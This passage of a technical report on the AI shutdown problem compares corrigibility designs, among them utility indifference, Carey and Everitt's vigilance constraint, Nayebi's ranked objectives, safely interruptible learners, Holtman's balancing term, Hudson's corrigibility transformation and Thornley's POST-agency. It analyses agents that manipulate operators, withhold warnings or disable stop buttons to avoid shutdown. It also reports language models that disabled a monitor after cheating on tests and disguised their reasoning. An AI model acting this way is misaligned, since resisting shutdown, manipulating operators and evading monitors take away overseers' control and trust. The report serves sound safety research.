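Both indifferent agents manipulate the operator if doing so earns any positive bonus $\gamma$, and then obey every request. With no shutdown request, the agent's normal utility is 1 for continuing, plus $\gamma$ if it has manipulated the operator. The utility-indifferent agent considers only this case, so manipulation raises its score from 1 to $1+\gamma$. The causally indifferent agent also considers a forced shutdown, but it can obey equally well there whether or not it has manipulated the operator, so it also gains from manipulating. If $\gamma$ were slightly negative, both would leave the operator alone.

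### Why a warning is worth nothing to either agent

An agent can also fail its operator without manipulating them, by never finding out what they need to know. Suppose a job in the workshop may give off toxic fumes. Finishing the job is worth 10 to the operator if the air stays clean and −40 if it doesn't. Under U_N, which leaves out the fumes, finishing is worth 10 either way. Stopping is worth 0 both to the operator and under U_N. Before the operator decides whether to stop the job, the agent can test the air and report the result, and the operator has no other way to find out.

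If the chance of fumes is 30 percent, an uninformed operator expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 from continuing, so they should stop the agent. An informed operator stops it only when there are fumes, and expects 0.7 × 10 = 7. The test and report are therefore worth 7 to the operator.

Testing the air and telling the operator the result are worth 0 to either indifferent agent. The utility-indifferent agent expects 10 if the button isn't pressed, whether or not it has tested the air. At equal weights, the causally indifferent agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 in either case. The result can't improve the agent's own choices, because U_N doesn't count fumes. Telling the operator can help only by changing whether the operator presses the button, and causal indifference excludes that effect from the score. Carey and Everitt say that causal indifference doesn't give the agent an incentive to inform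 the human properly.

Utility indifference can reward the agent for warning its operator about news that is bad according to U_N, because the agent gains if the operator then presses the button. But this is the same incentive to manage the news, and it doesn't reward warnings about harms that U_N omits.

Warning an operator also conflicts with the desideratum that an agent have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. A warning about fumes makes the operator more likely to press the shutdown button, as it is meant to. Thorstad avoids the conflict by dropping that desideratum, but he also treats non-deception as outside the shutdown problem.

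### Making vigilance a requirement

In Carey and Everitt's algorithm, constrained optimisation, the agent maximises a utility function $R$ but may choose only among policies that are obedient, cautious and certain to leave the operator vigilant. If any such policy exists, the one it chooses is shutdown instructable by definition. In Example 25, the agent would give up the bonus for manipulation, however large, and the operator would get 1.5.

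Vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of $U$, the operator's true utility function. If designers could write down $U$, they could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this dependence on $U$ makes the algorithm an unsatisfactory solution, since corrigibility is supposed to protect operators from errors in the agent's utility function.

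They suggest several methods that might approximate vigilance without full knowledge of $U$. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, or designers could train the agent to describe its plan's consequences in detail. Indifference methods could remove incentives to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could detect lies. To encourage caution, they suggest penalties that steer the agent towards small or reversible effects. They expect some existing methods not to meet the definition, because it requires vigilance with probability 1.

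Not all of these substitutes would help with the fumes. An interpretability tool could reveal that the agent knew about them and kept quiet, but if the agent never tested the air, the tool would find no such knowledge. Removing the agent's incentive to lie wouldn't give it a reason to test. Debate seems more promising, because a debater rewarded for exposing a plan's flaws has a reason to look for them. But that reason comes from the debate's reward, and an indifferent agent wouldn't have it.

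The vigilance constraint wouldn't always make the agent inform its operator, even with perfect knowledge of $U$. If $R$ is $U_N$ and the chance of fumes is 30 percent, the agent can't continue with an uninformed operator who lets it work, because that operator isn't vigilant. The agent gets 0 from shutting down and 7 from testing and reporting, so it would give up as much as 7 to test and report.

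If the chance of fumes is only 10 percent, an uninformed operator expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 from continuing, so letting the agent work is consistent with vigilance. An informed operator would expect 9, which makes the report worth 4 to the operator. But the report would reduce the agent's expected utility from 10 to 9, because the operator would sometimes stop the job. The agent therefore has a reason not to test the air. If the operator had a fume detector, the agent would even have a reason to disconnect it, and all three conditions would still hold.

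Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. This seems too strong. Their definition judges the operator by the information the operator has, so the agent can withhold bad news as long as continuing still looks worthwhile to the operator on average. The operator is guaranteed not to expect a loss overall, but could still have a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 units of utility.

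### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, criticises Carey and Everitt's approach for assuming access to an explicit account of human utility. Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate objectives, in descending order of priority:

1. **Deference.** The agent gets 1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
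2. **Switch access.** It loses utility if it changes the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets 1 if everything it tells the operator is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses utility if its action changes how well various other goals could be achieved.
5. **The task.** It gets the ordinary task utility, which must lie between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, $U_A = \sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with the weights far enough apart that gains on lower objectives can't make up for a violation of a higher one. For example, suppose $B=1$, the smallest possible impact penalty is 1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Acting without approval then loses 14 on deference and can gain at most 13 on the other objectives (8 on truthfulness, 3 on impact and 2 on the task). A lie loses 8 and can gain at most 5.

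Nayebi's Theorem 1 applies this to a single round of the off-switch game with private information. The best policy always waits for approval, keeps the switch working, sends only true messages and minimises its impact. Within those limits, it pursues the task. Unlike the agents that Garber and colleagues studied, this agent waits regardless of what each side knows or how irrational the operator is.

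Theorem 2 allows for errors in learning the objectives and in planning. If $\varepsilon$ is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned utility, the probability of a violation is at most $C\varepsilon$, where $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, $C = 7/3$, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.03 gives a bound of 7 percent.

Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds and to subagents that inherit the same objectives, but under much stronger assumptions. Larger weights can satisfy the theorem's conditions only if a reward one round later counts for less than half as much as one now. Otherwise, Nayebi proposes limiting the size of rewards. The guarantee that the human benefits over many rounds is informative only if the worst expected task utility in any safe round is at least $B$, the most that any round can yield, and few realistic tasks would meet that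 condition.

Nayebi also shows that an agent can be corrigible and still do harm. Suppose an action is worth −2 to the operator, stopping is worth −1, and the operator approves every request. The agent waits, tells the truth, receives approval and takes the action, which leaves the operator worse off than stopping would. The ranking ensures obedience without access to the operator's utility function, but to prove that the operator benefits in a single round, Nayebi assumes that the operator is vigilant, as Carey and Everitt's propositions do, and that stopping is worth at least 0 on average.

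### Truthfulness without inquiry

None of the four safety objectives rewards the agent for gathering information. The truthfulness objective doesn't require the agent to say anything, so an agent that stays silent gets the full score of 1. Nayebi acknowledges in the proof that a true message can leave out crucial information, and relies on the low-impact objective to prevent irreversible actions that the operator hasn't explicitly approved. But an operator who doesn't know about the fumes may well approve the job. The single-round game also gives neither side a way to gather information, since chance determines what each side observes.

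Only the task objective can give the agent a reason to inform the operator. Once the agent has met the higher objectives, it chooses the true message with the highest expected task utility, given how the operator will respond. In a version of the game where the agent could test the air first, its incentive would depend on what the task utility measured. The table gives the value of testing and reporting, assuming that the operator is vigilant and that neither step affects the higher objectives.

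| Whose objective | 10 percent chance of fumes | 30 percent chance of fumes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 4 | 7 |
| Either indifferent agent | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained agent maximising U_N | −1 | 7 |
| Ranked objectives, with U_N as the task | −1 | 7 |
| Ranked objectives, with the operator's own utility as the task | 4 | 7 |

The ranked agent matches the operator in both cases only if its task utility already accounts for the fumes, and then the operator has less need to correct it. If its task utility is U_N, the agent informs the operator at 30 percent because a vigilant operator would otherwise refuse permission. It gives up some utility to report because it would lose utility if stopped, and indifference methods remove that loss. If the operator would approve the job anyway, reporting would lower the agent's expected utility from 10 to 7, so it would not report.

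The low-impact objective might even discourage warnings. In a revised workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, Nayebi writes that the agent is penalised for raising or lowering the probability of an OFF press. A warning that persuaded the operator to stop the job would raise that probability. Because low impact outranks the task, the agent would stay silent even if its task utility counted the fumes. However, the accompanying formula measures only whether someone could switch the agent off, which a warning doesn't change. The agent would therefore avoid giving its operator reasons to press OFF only if designers followed the description instead of the formula.

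A reward for true answers can make an agent investigate if it isn't allowed to stay silent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who is rewarded for every correct call, as judged by an infallible video review after the match. The referee does best by making whichever call seems most likely to be right, and so follows linesmen who seem trustworthy. Suppose the workshop agent had to say whether there were fumes, and received a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. At a 30 percent chance of fumes, answering "no" without a test would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With a test it would always get 1, so the test would be worth 0.6.

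This works only if someone asks about fumes and can later check the answer, and an operator who has never thought of fumes won't ask. Carey lists as an open problem how to give an AI system an incentive to supply all the information its overseer needs to remain vigilant. Carey adds that a system might be unable to explain its actions even if it would benefit from doing so.

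## Learning from the real world while planning as if no stop will come

An agent needs no incentive to look for a fact that it will learn anyway, so some designs let the agent learn from everything that happens to it, including stops, and apply indifference only when it chooses what to do. Such an agent can have accurate beliefs about its stop button but no use for them.

### Learners that an operator can interrupt

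In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) study reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains on half of the trips outside, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore average 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

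"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than as an event in the world. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy, such as stopping all movement. The learning algorithm processes these actions as if the agent had chosen them itself. The agent is safely interruptible if its own choices approach those that would be best with no further interruptions.

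Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the agent takes $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. The two algorithms move the estimate towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}}).$$

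Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best next action, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if the operator forced it.

In the workshop, ignoring discounting, Q-learning learns the correct value of −20 for stopping halfway through a long job. But it values starting the job using only the best next action, which is to carry on, so the −20 doesn't affect that value. Sarsa averages over what actually happens and values starting the job at 4, as the ordinary agent does.

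| Learner | Long job | Short job | Price of the forecast | Price of the stop test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarsa | 4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

Sarsa learns the same valuations as the ordinary agent, and also the same incentive to disable the button. If it could reach the button, it would learn to give up as much as 10 − 4.8 = 5.2 to disable it. Q-learning would give up nothing. It behaves like an agent with effective disbelief in stops, even though it records them correctly.

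Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state world to prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible. One route earns 1 per step but passes through a state where the operator can stop the agent. Staying put earns 0.9 per step. If each step halves the value of later rewards, the route is worth 2 without interruptions and staying put is worth 1.8. If at least half of the visits end in a stop, the route is worth at most 1.75, and Sarsa learns to stay where nobody can stop it. They fix this with a small change called Safe Sarsa, which updates using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. Safe Sarsa therefore ends up with the same values as Q-learning and, like Q-learning, would give up no reward for information about stops.

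Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data would be a worse fix. Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce a bias. It amounts to conditioning on the button not being pressed, which is what led the 2015 agent to manage the news.

### Stops that sometimes have to fail

If a stop always takes effect in some state, the agent never learns what it would have earned by continuing from there. Q-learning then takes the maximum of estimates that have never been corrected by experience. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make stops fail at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero.

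In one of their schedules, on the $n$th visit to a state the agent tries a random action with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$, and a stop fails with probability $c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. With $m$ possible actions, the agent takes each one on that visit with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{cc'}{mn}.$$

The sum of $1/n$ grows without limit, so the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, provided it can reach any state from any other. If the probability of failure fell as fast as $1/n$, the sum would be finite, and the agent might permanently stop trying some action.

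With $c' = 1$, a stop fails 10 percent of the time on the hundredth visit and 1 percent on the ten-thousandth. Another schedule depends only on the time $t$ and lets stops fail with probability $c'/\log t$, which is still about 7 percent after a million steps. The agent's estimates stay accurate because its designers accept a button that sometimes fails, not because the agent gives anything up to improve them. An unreliable button may be acceptable in a simulator, but much less so in a warehouse.

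Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to a far more capable learner, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. It is related to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. They chose it over AIXI, the obvious candidate, because AIXI may never explore enough to find the best behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter's agent goes through a fixed list of possible environments and acts on the first one that fits everything it has seen. Now and then it explores at random for a while. To rule out a wrong environment, it needs some of these bursts to run without interruption.

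With Lattimore and Hutter's original rate of exploration, the chance that a stop fails could shrink only as $1/\log\log t$, which is still 38 percent after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong make the agent explore more often, which lets that chance fall as $1/\log(t+1)$. They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best uninterrupted behaviour then tends to zero in any computable deterministic environment. The theorem shows that even a very general learner needn't learn to resist interruption, but it concerns the limit and implies little about the agent's behaviour at any particular time.

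Hudson objects that this approach requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. The objection seems too strong about the signals, because Orseau and Armstrong's definition lets an interruption depend on the current state, which may include the signal. A Q-learner that sees the signal still values its state by the reward it could get if it continued, so it has no reason to avoid the signal.

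The objection is right about the agent, though. Suppose the warehouse robot's learning algorithm records being carried indoors as the world's response to trying to fetch a box. Fetching a box then averages 0.5 in its table. Q-learning assumes the robot will take the best next action, but that doesn't help here because the loss comes from the world's response, not from a forced choice. Q-learning therefore keeps the robot indoors, just as Sarsa does. An agent that understood its own hardware could see every stop this way.

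Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle stops announced in advance, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. They want the agent to prepare for these stops so that its current tasks suffer little damage, and think this "may require a completely different solution". Even if their safe learners predicted the nightly stop perfectly, they would still start a long job at 1:55 a.m., because they plan as if no stop will come.

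### Balancing the reward at the moment of the press

Holtman's correction, unlike Orseau and Armstrong's method, works through the agent's reward. The balancing term that it adds when people press the button in state $x$ is

$$f(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x),$$

the value of continuing from there minus the value of shutting down.

The simulated agent in the car factory predicts its world perfectly, so the simulations can't measure how much it would give up to learn more. They do show which knowledge affects its choices. Without the balancing term, an agent that could move the stop-button press by two steps each time it lobbied postponed it past the end of a 25-step run. With the term, the agent never lobbied, even when lobbying once could move the press by five steps.

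The agent also ignored the press when deciding whether to invest, as it had with the petrol upgrade that it never used. At step 3, it could pause petrol production to improve the electric line, the only line it would use after step 6. It did so only if the improved line could build at least 25 electric cars per step. It turned down an improvement from 10 cars to 20, which would have doubled its output after the press, because 10 petrol cars already earned 20 per step. In the workshop, such an agent would value the forecast and the stop test at 0 and the shelf report at 5.

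The agent has a reason to protect its shutdown reward, but not its shutdown equipment. Suppose continuing is worth 10 and a proper shutdown is worth 6. After a press, the agent gets the value of the shutdown plus a balancing term, which is 6 + (10 − 6) = 10. If broken equipment reduces the value of a shutdown to 2, both 6s become 2, and the agent still gets 2 + (10 − 2) = 10. But suppose the value falls to 2 because someone rewrites the shutdown reward so that the agent later does the wrong things. The balancing term still subtracts the 6 that an intact agent would have earned, so the total is 2 + (10 − 6) = 6. Holtman proves that the agent avoids such changes as long as there is some chance of a press.

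Evidence about tampering can therefore be worth something to this agent. Suppose the 30 percent risk in the workshop were that something would rewrite the shutdown reward, with the same loss of 20 after a press, and that blocking the rewrite lowered utility by 1. A test for this threat would be worth 0.7 to the agent, the same as the stop test is worth to the ordinary agent. But the agent needs the protection only if a press is coming, so the forecast would also be worth 0.8 to it, and it would give up as much as 1 to rule out the press. Holtman's first proof of corrigibility doesn't cover this kind of threat, because it assumes the world behaves the same way whichever reward function the agent has.

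The simulated agent also protected its reward function only up to a limit. It refused to delete the balancing term in exchange for four extra petrol cars but agreed to do so for six. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the limit to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make the agent devote many resources to guarding against unlikely dangers, such as giant meteorites, and would make it easy to blackmail.

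Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90 percent of the balancing term. The agent then cared whether it could stop a subagent's assembly line, which it does not when it receives the full term, but it also lobbied a little for the button to be pressed later. The workshop example shows that this tradeoff can be a bad one. If the agent receives a share $k$ of the term, a press leaves it with $kV_N + (1-k)V_S$.

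| Share paid | Price of the forecast | Price of the stop test | What it would give up to rule out a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| 50 percent | 1.6 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 90 percent | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 100 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts only the choice of job. At 90 percent, the agent already has a reason to interfere with the button but still has no reason to buy either piece of evidence.

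### Separate models for learning and planning

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an agent that behaves in much the same way without a balancing term. The agent records what it observes, and a learning system uses the records to predict how the world will respond to each action. The agent then uses these predictions, the current state and its reward function to build a second model for planning. In this planning model, people can still press the stop button, but pressing it doesn't stop the agent. The agent finds the best plan in this model and takes the planned action in the real world. If someone presses the real stop button, a separate rule makes the agent do nothing from then on.

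The same method covers changes of goal. Suppose operators can type a new reward function into a terminal. An agent that took the terminal into account when planning might enter a function that gives it $10^{10000}$ reward per step instead of making ten paperclips. The counterfactual planner assumes that today's reward function will apply at every future step, so it has no incentive to enter a new one. It behaves exactly like an agent that Holtman had built with a balancing term in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020). That paper describes its safety layer as suppressing the incentive to control such updates "partly or fully".

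Because learning is separate from planning, the agent's accurate beliefs come from the learning system, which is judged only by how closely its predictions match the world, whatever the reward function is. It may correctly predict that the operator will press the button at noon and that a faulty stop routine will then wreck the workshop's machinery. The planning model includes the press but not the stop, so in that model the plan continues past noon and the fault does no damage. Both the forecast and the stop test are therefore worth 0 to the agent.

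The agent also plans as if its current predictions were final, so it never plans an experiment to improve them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests adding random exploration, but acknowledges that a random action might damage a safety device. Exploration can also miss things. For example, if nobody has pressed the button for a year, the records may contain no evidence of whether the stop routine still works.

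An accurate prediction that the agent ignores can still be useful to its designers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a monitor that adds up the predicted chances of a breach of the agent's protected hardware between 50 and 500 steps ahead, and alerts people or shuts the agent down if the total is too high. Similarly, an operator could read a prediction of toxic fumes directly from the learned model, if the model had data on the air.

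The agent may want some evidence about the button for other reasons. Suppose it considers threatening people to make them produce paperclips. The people in the planning model don't know that their button has no effect, so they may try to press it instead of giving in. The threat works better if the agent blocks the button first, so the agent would benefit from learning who might press it and how quickly. One suggested safeguard stops the agent whenever its expected utility rises above a set limit, on the grounds that a plan to coerce everyone would probably have very high expected utility, but a plan with more modest expected gains would not trigger it.

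### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's method, the corrigibility transformation, lets the agent refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, each time it acts, without losing any reward. The agent therefore has no reason to spend effort on more elaborate resistance, such as disabling the shutdown button.

The transformation then removes the reason to refuse. Let $Q_G(s,a,\text{refuse})$ be the total future reward that the agent predicts under its original goal $G$ if it takes action $a$, refuses any update and keeps pursuing $G$. The new reward is

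$$R_C(s,a) = Q_G(s,a,\text{refuse}) + \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if the agent accepts updates,}\\ 0 & \text{if it refuses,}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is a small bonus. The agent cares only about this immediate reward.

In the workshop, with a bonus of 0.5, starting the long job and accepting a shutdown scores 10.5, while starting it and refusing scores 10. If disabling the button lowers utility by 1, doing that first reduces these scores to 9.5 and 9. The agent therefore starts the long job and lets the operator stop it.

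Hudson proves that this works for any goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The agent's best actions stay the same even if its goal is guaranteed to survive an update. Until the first update request, it does as well by the original goal as an agent that pursues that goal directly, and no other corrigible goal does better. This performance result assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions, not its goal. Hudson also notes that the transformation doesn't discourage actions that block updates at no loss to the agent, so designers must ensure that interfering with the update channel always takes some effort.

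Hudson extends the right of refusal to updates of any agent that the first agent creates, so the first agent loses nothing by building obedient helpers. Hudson also penalizes creating an agent that isn't corrigible or might build others that aren't. This penalty is larger than the difference in value between any two actions, and Hudson proves that the agent then never creates such an agent. The proof takes the list of forbidden actions as given, and Hudson suggests approximating it, for now, by actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The penalty applies when the agent creates a helper, so it gives the agent no reason to check later whether the helper's stop routine still works.

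### Tiles, fruit and a monitor

In Hudson's first gridworld, an agent has to cross two tiles to reach a target. Each tile shuts it down with probability 0.9 unless the agent first presses a button that disables the tile. Only one of the tiles is the official channel for shutdown requests. The agent should disable only the unofficial tile, cross the official one and accept a shutdown if a request comes. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times.

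| Training | Accepts official shutdown, both tiles active (%) | Accepts it, only official tile active (%) | Reaches target, only unofficial tile active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1 | 92.2 | 100 |
| Ordinary reward | 6.3 | 7.8 | 98.4 |
| Small reward for accepting | 6.3 | 7.8 | 96.9 |
| Large reward for accepting | 9.4 | 9.4 | 98.4 |
| No ability to refuse | 0 | 1.6 | 62.5 |

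Shutdown requests came only 90 percent of the time, and the transformed agents accepted about all of them. Taking away the ability to refuse backfired, because agents that couldn't refuse disabled the official tile in 62.5 percent of runs when both tiles were active and in 79.7 percent when only the official tile was active.

In the second gridworld, agents collect ripe and unripe fruit for a reward of 1 each. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it usually triggers an update that makes the agent collect only ripe fruit. Where fruit covered 60 percent of the tiles, transformed agents accepted an update in 97.7 percent of runs, agents given a large reward for accepting did so in 96.4 percent, and ordinary agents did so in 5.1 percent. Where fruit covered only 20 percent of the tiles, the rate was 95 percent for transformed agents and 74.4 percent for agents given the large reward.

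Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit. In the richest world they picked 0.33 pieces of it per run, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents, and their harvest of ripe fruit fell from 8.09 to 5.44. These agents had a reason to find out which fruit would trigger an update, whereas that information has no value to a transformed agent.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models. They were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if they cheated. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4 percent of the time. A prompt that described the transformed goal reduced this to 1 percent. This is weak evidence, because the prompt included an explicit instruction not to disable the monitor. The drop in attempts to disguise their reasoning, from 17.3 percent to 0.1 percent, is stronger evidence, because the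 prompt still suggested that disguise could help.

### Putting the missing prices into the goal

Like Holtman's agents, a transformed agent has no incentive to seek the forecast or run the stop test. If it refuses every shutdown in the imagined future that sets its reward, a coming button press can't interrupt a long job there and a faulty stop routine never runs. The agent still has to learn from experience to predict this imagined future. Hudson suggests letting some accepted updates fail during training so that the agent can learn what would have happened if it had refused them, much as Orseau and Armstrong let some stops fail.

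Hudson suggests that designers address such gaps by adding further concerns, such as making shutdown harmless, to the original goal. This works for the stop test. Suppose the workshop goal subtracts 4 whenever the stop routine is faulty, which is the average amount the ordinary agent loses from a known fault. This agent then loses as much on average as the ordinary one if it leaves the routine untested and unrepaired, so the test is again worth 0.7. The agent has no reason to influence the press, because the goal subtracts the 4 whether or not a press comes.

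The agent's interest in the forecast is harder to restore, because its goal would have to include the damage done when a press interrupts a long job. The agent could avoid that loss by preventing the press, though not by refusing to shut down. If its goal included the ordinary agent's payoffs, the transformed agent would value the forecast at 3.2, but it would again give up as much as 5.2 to disable the button.

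## Agents that are neutral about how long they run

If forecasting a shutdown matters to an agent, the agent usually also has a stake in whether the shutdown button is pressed. The designs described so far remove that stake by changing the score the agent gets if it is shut down. Elliott Thornley, whose theorem on shutdown-averse agents appears at the start of this report, instead proposes training the agent to have no preference between running for a short time and a long time.

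### Three theorems and a way out

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems and treats their assumptions as a list of conditions that a design could violate to avoid the conclusions. The first theorem is that an agent that prefers one state of the shutdown button will act to bring that state about, mainly because an agent that prefers one outcome to another also prefers a higher chance of getting it.

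The second theorem concerns how often an agent will have such a preference. It assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, and that if it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to either option decides the choice. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run. There are 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, and at most 6 are ties, so the agent prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

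The third theorem adds patience, the willingness to accept less now for more later. If the agent ranks uninterrupted runs by their total number of facts, it prefers 5 facts now and 4 later (9 in total) over 6 now and 2 later (8), and prefers either over 7 now and none later (7).

- If it also prefers 6 followed by 2 to 6 followed by a shutdown, it must prefer 5 followed by 4 to that shutdown. It will give up a fact now to avoid the press.
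- If it has the opposite preference, it must prefer 6 followed by a shutdown to 7 followed by 0. It will give up a fact now to be shut down.
- If it is indifferent, it will do both.

A more patient agent will give up more to avoid being shut down. Patience also makes an agent more useful, so designers face a trade-off between usefulness and willingness to be shut down.

According to Thornley, Armstrong's compensated agents avoid the problem because their ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. Thornley instead avoids it by giving up completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between a short run that yields 3 facts and a long run that yields 2, and still lack one if the short run yields 4.

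### From no preference to neutrality

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls the target Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a full history of the agent's actions and their results, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

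Thornley argues that this neutrality would not lead the agent to resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between fixed running times. An early shutdown might be 1 percent likely if the agent resists and 99 percent likely if it doesn't, but neither choice makes any running time impossible. An agent that gave some running time a probability of zero could never revise that by updating on evidence, and would bet against that running time at any odds. Every real choice is therefore between uncertain plans with the same set of possible running times.

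The next step uses a condition that Thornley illustrates with ice cream. A spinning wheel decides your flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours on it. If the seller offered to bias the wheel for a dollar, you would refuse, because you would be paying to shift probability between flavours you don't rank. Applied to running times, this condition gives neutrality, which means the agent chooses one plan over another if it is at least as good given each possible running time and better given at least one.

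For example, a paperclip maker can allow a shutdown or resist it, and resisting loses one paperclip.

| Plan | Clips if it runs one step | Clips if it runs two steps | Chance of two steps | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists the shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields one more clip than resisting would, however long the agent runs. For the same reason, a neutral agent does not seek a shutdown whenever seeking one uses up resources.

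Neutrality is the weak indifference condition from the impossibility proof about bets, applied to how long the agent runs instead of whether the shutdown button is pressed. A neutral agent with consistent preferences must therefore sometimes turn down the better of two bets that don't affect how long it runs.

The agent can still block a shutdown by accident. In Thornley's example, it builds a paperclip factory over the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. The agent wouldn't spend any resources on a survey to locate the button, since the survey couldn't help it make paperclips. Thornley proposes installing several independent ways to shut the agent down.

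### The scoring rule

Neutrality alone doesn't settle choices in which one plan is better for short runs and another for long ones. With some further conditions on rational preference, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, which does. The agent chooses the plan $X$ with the highest

$$\sum_{l \in L} u_l(X_l),$$

where $L$ is the set of possible running times, $X_l$ is what the plan leads to given running time $l$, and $u_l$ is the agent's expected utility for runs of that length. The probability of each running time appears nowhere in the sum.

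The scales of the functions $u_l$ act as weights. If a dollar earned in a short run counts half as much as a dollar earned in a long one, the agent behaves as if short runs were half as likely. Designers can set the scales by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable gambles. Writing $U$ for utility on a common scale and $w_l$ for weights that add up to 1, the score becomes

$$\sum_{l \in L} w_l\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid l, X].$$

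A neutral agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect how long it runs, but the neutral agent can still have accurate beliefs about its influence.

### Prices in the workshop

The workshop has two running times, one for a press and one for no press. Let U_S and U_N be the agent's utilities for them, and let $w$ be the weight on the press. The forecast in the example must now be almost always right instead of infallible, because an infallible forecast would make one of the two running times impossible.

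Suppose $w = 0.2$ and the forecast makes a press 99.9 percent likely. The long job still scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the short job 4.8. These scores are the same as before the forecast, and they would be the same if it had predicted no press. The agent does the short job whatever the forecast predicts, so the forecast is worth nothing to it.

The result changes if the agent can commit in advance to following the forecast. If the button isn't pressed, the forecast will almost certainly have predicted that, and the agent will do the long job for 10. If the button is pressed, the agent will do the short job for 0. This plan scores 8, so the forecast and the commitment together are worth 3.2. Without the commitment, the agent would abandon the plan as soon as the forecast arrived, so Good's theorem doesn't apply to this agent.

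| Evidence | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 0.2$ | $w = 0.02$ | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, agent free to choose afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Forecast, agent bound to follow it | 2 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Stop test | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shelf report | 2.5 | 4 | 4.9 | 4 |

The stop test keeps its value at the first two weights because a faulty routine makes runs that end in a press go worse. This holds only if designers trained the agent to count damage done after the signal arrives. But if a broken wire between the button and the agent just makes the signal less likely to arrive, it changes only the probabilities of the running times, so the agent would give up nothing to find or fix it.

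Information about dangers other than shutdown also keeps its value. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot hit by a car has not been shut down. In one example, a robot will receive the signal at the fifth step whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of earning 4 or nothing, for an average of 2. It earns 3 if it waits for the traffic to clear, so it waits. A report showing whether it could cross safely would raise its average to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, so it would give up as much as 0.5 to get one.

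### When a shutdown is probably near

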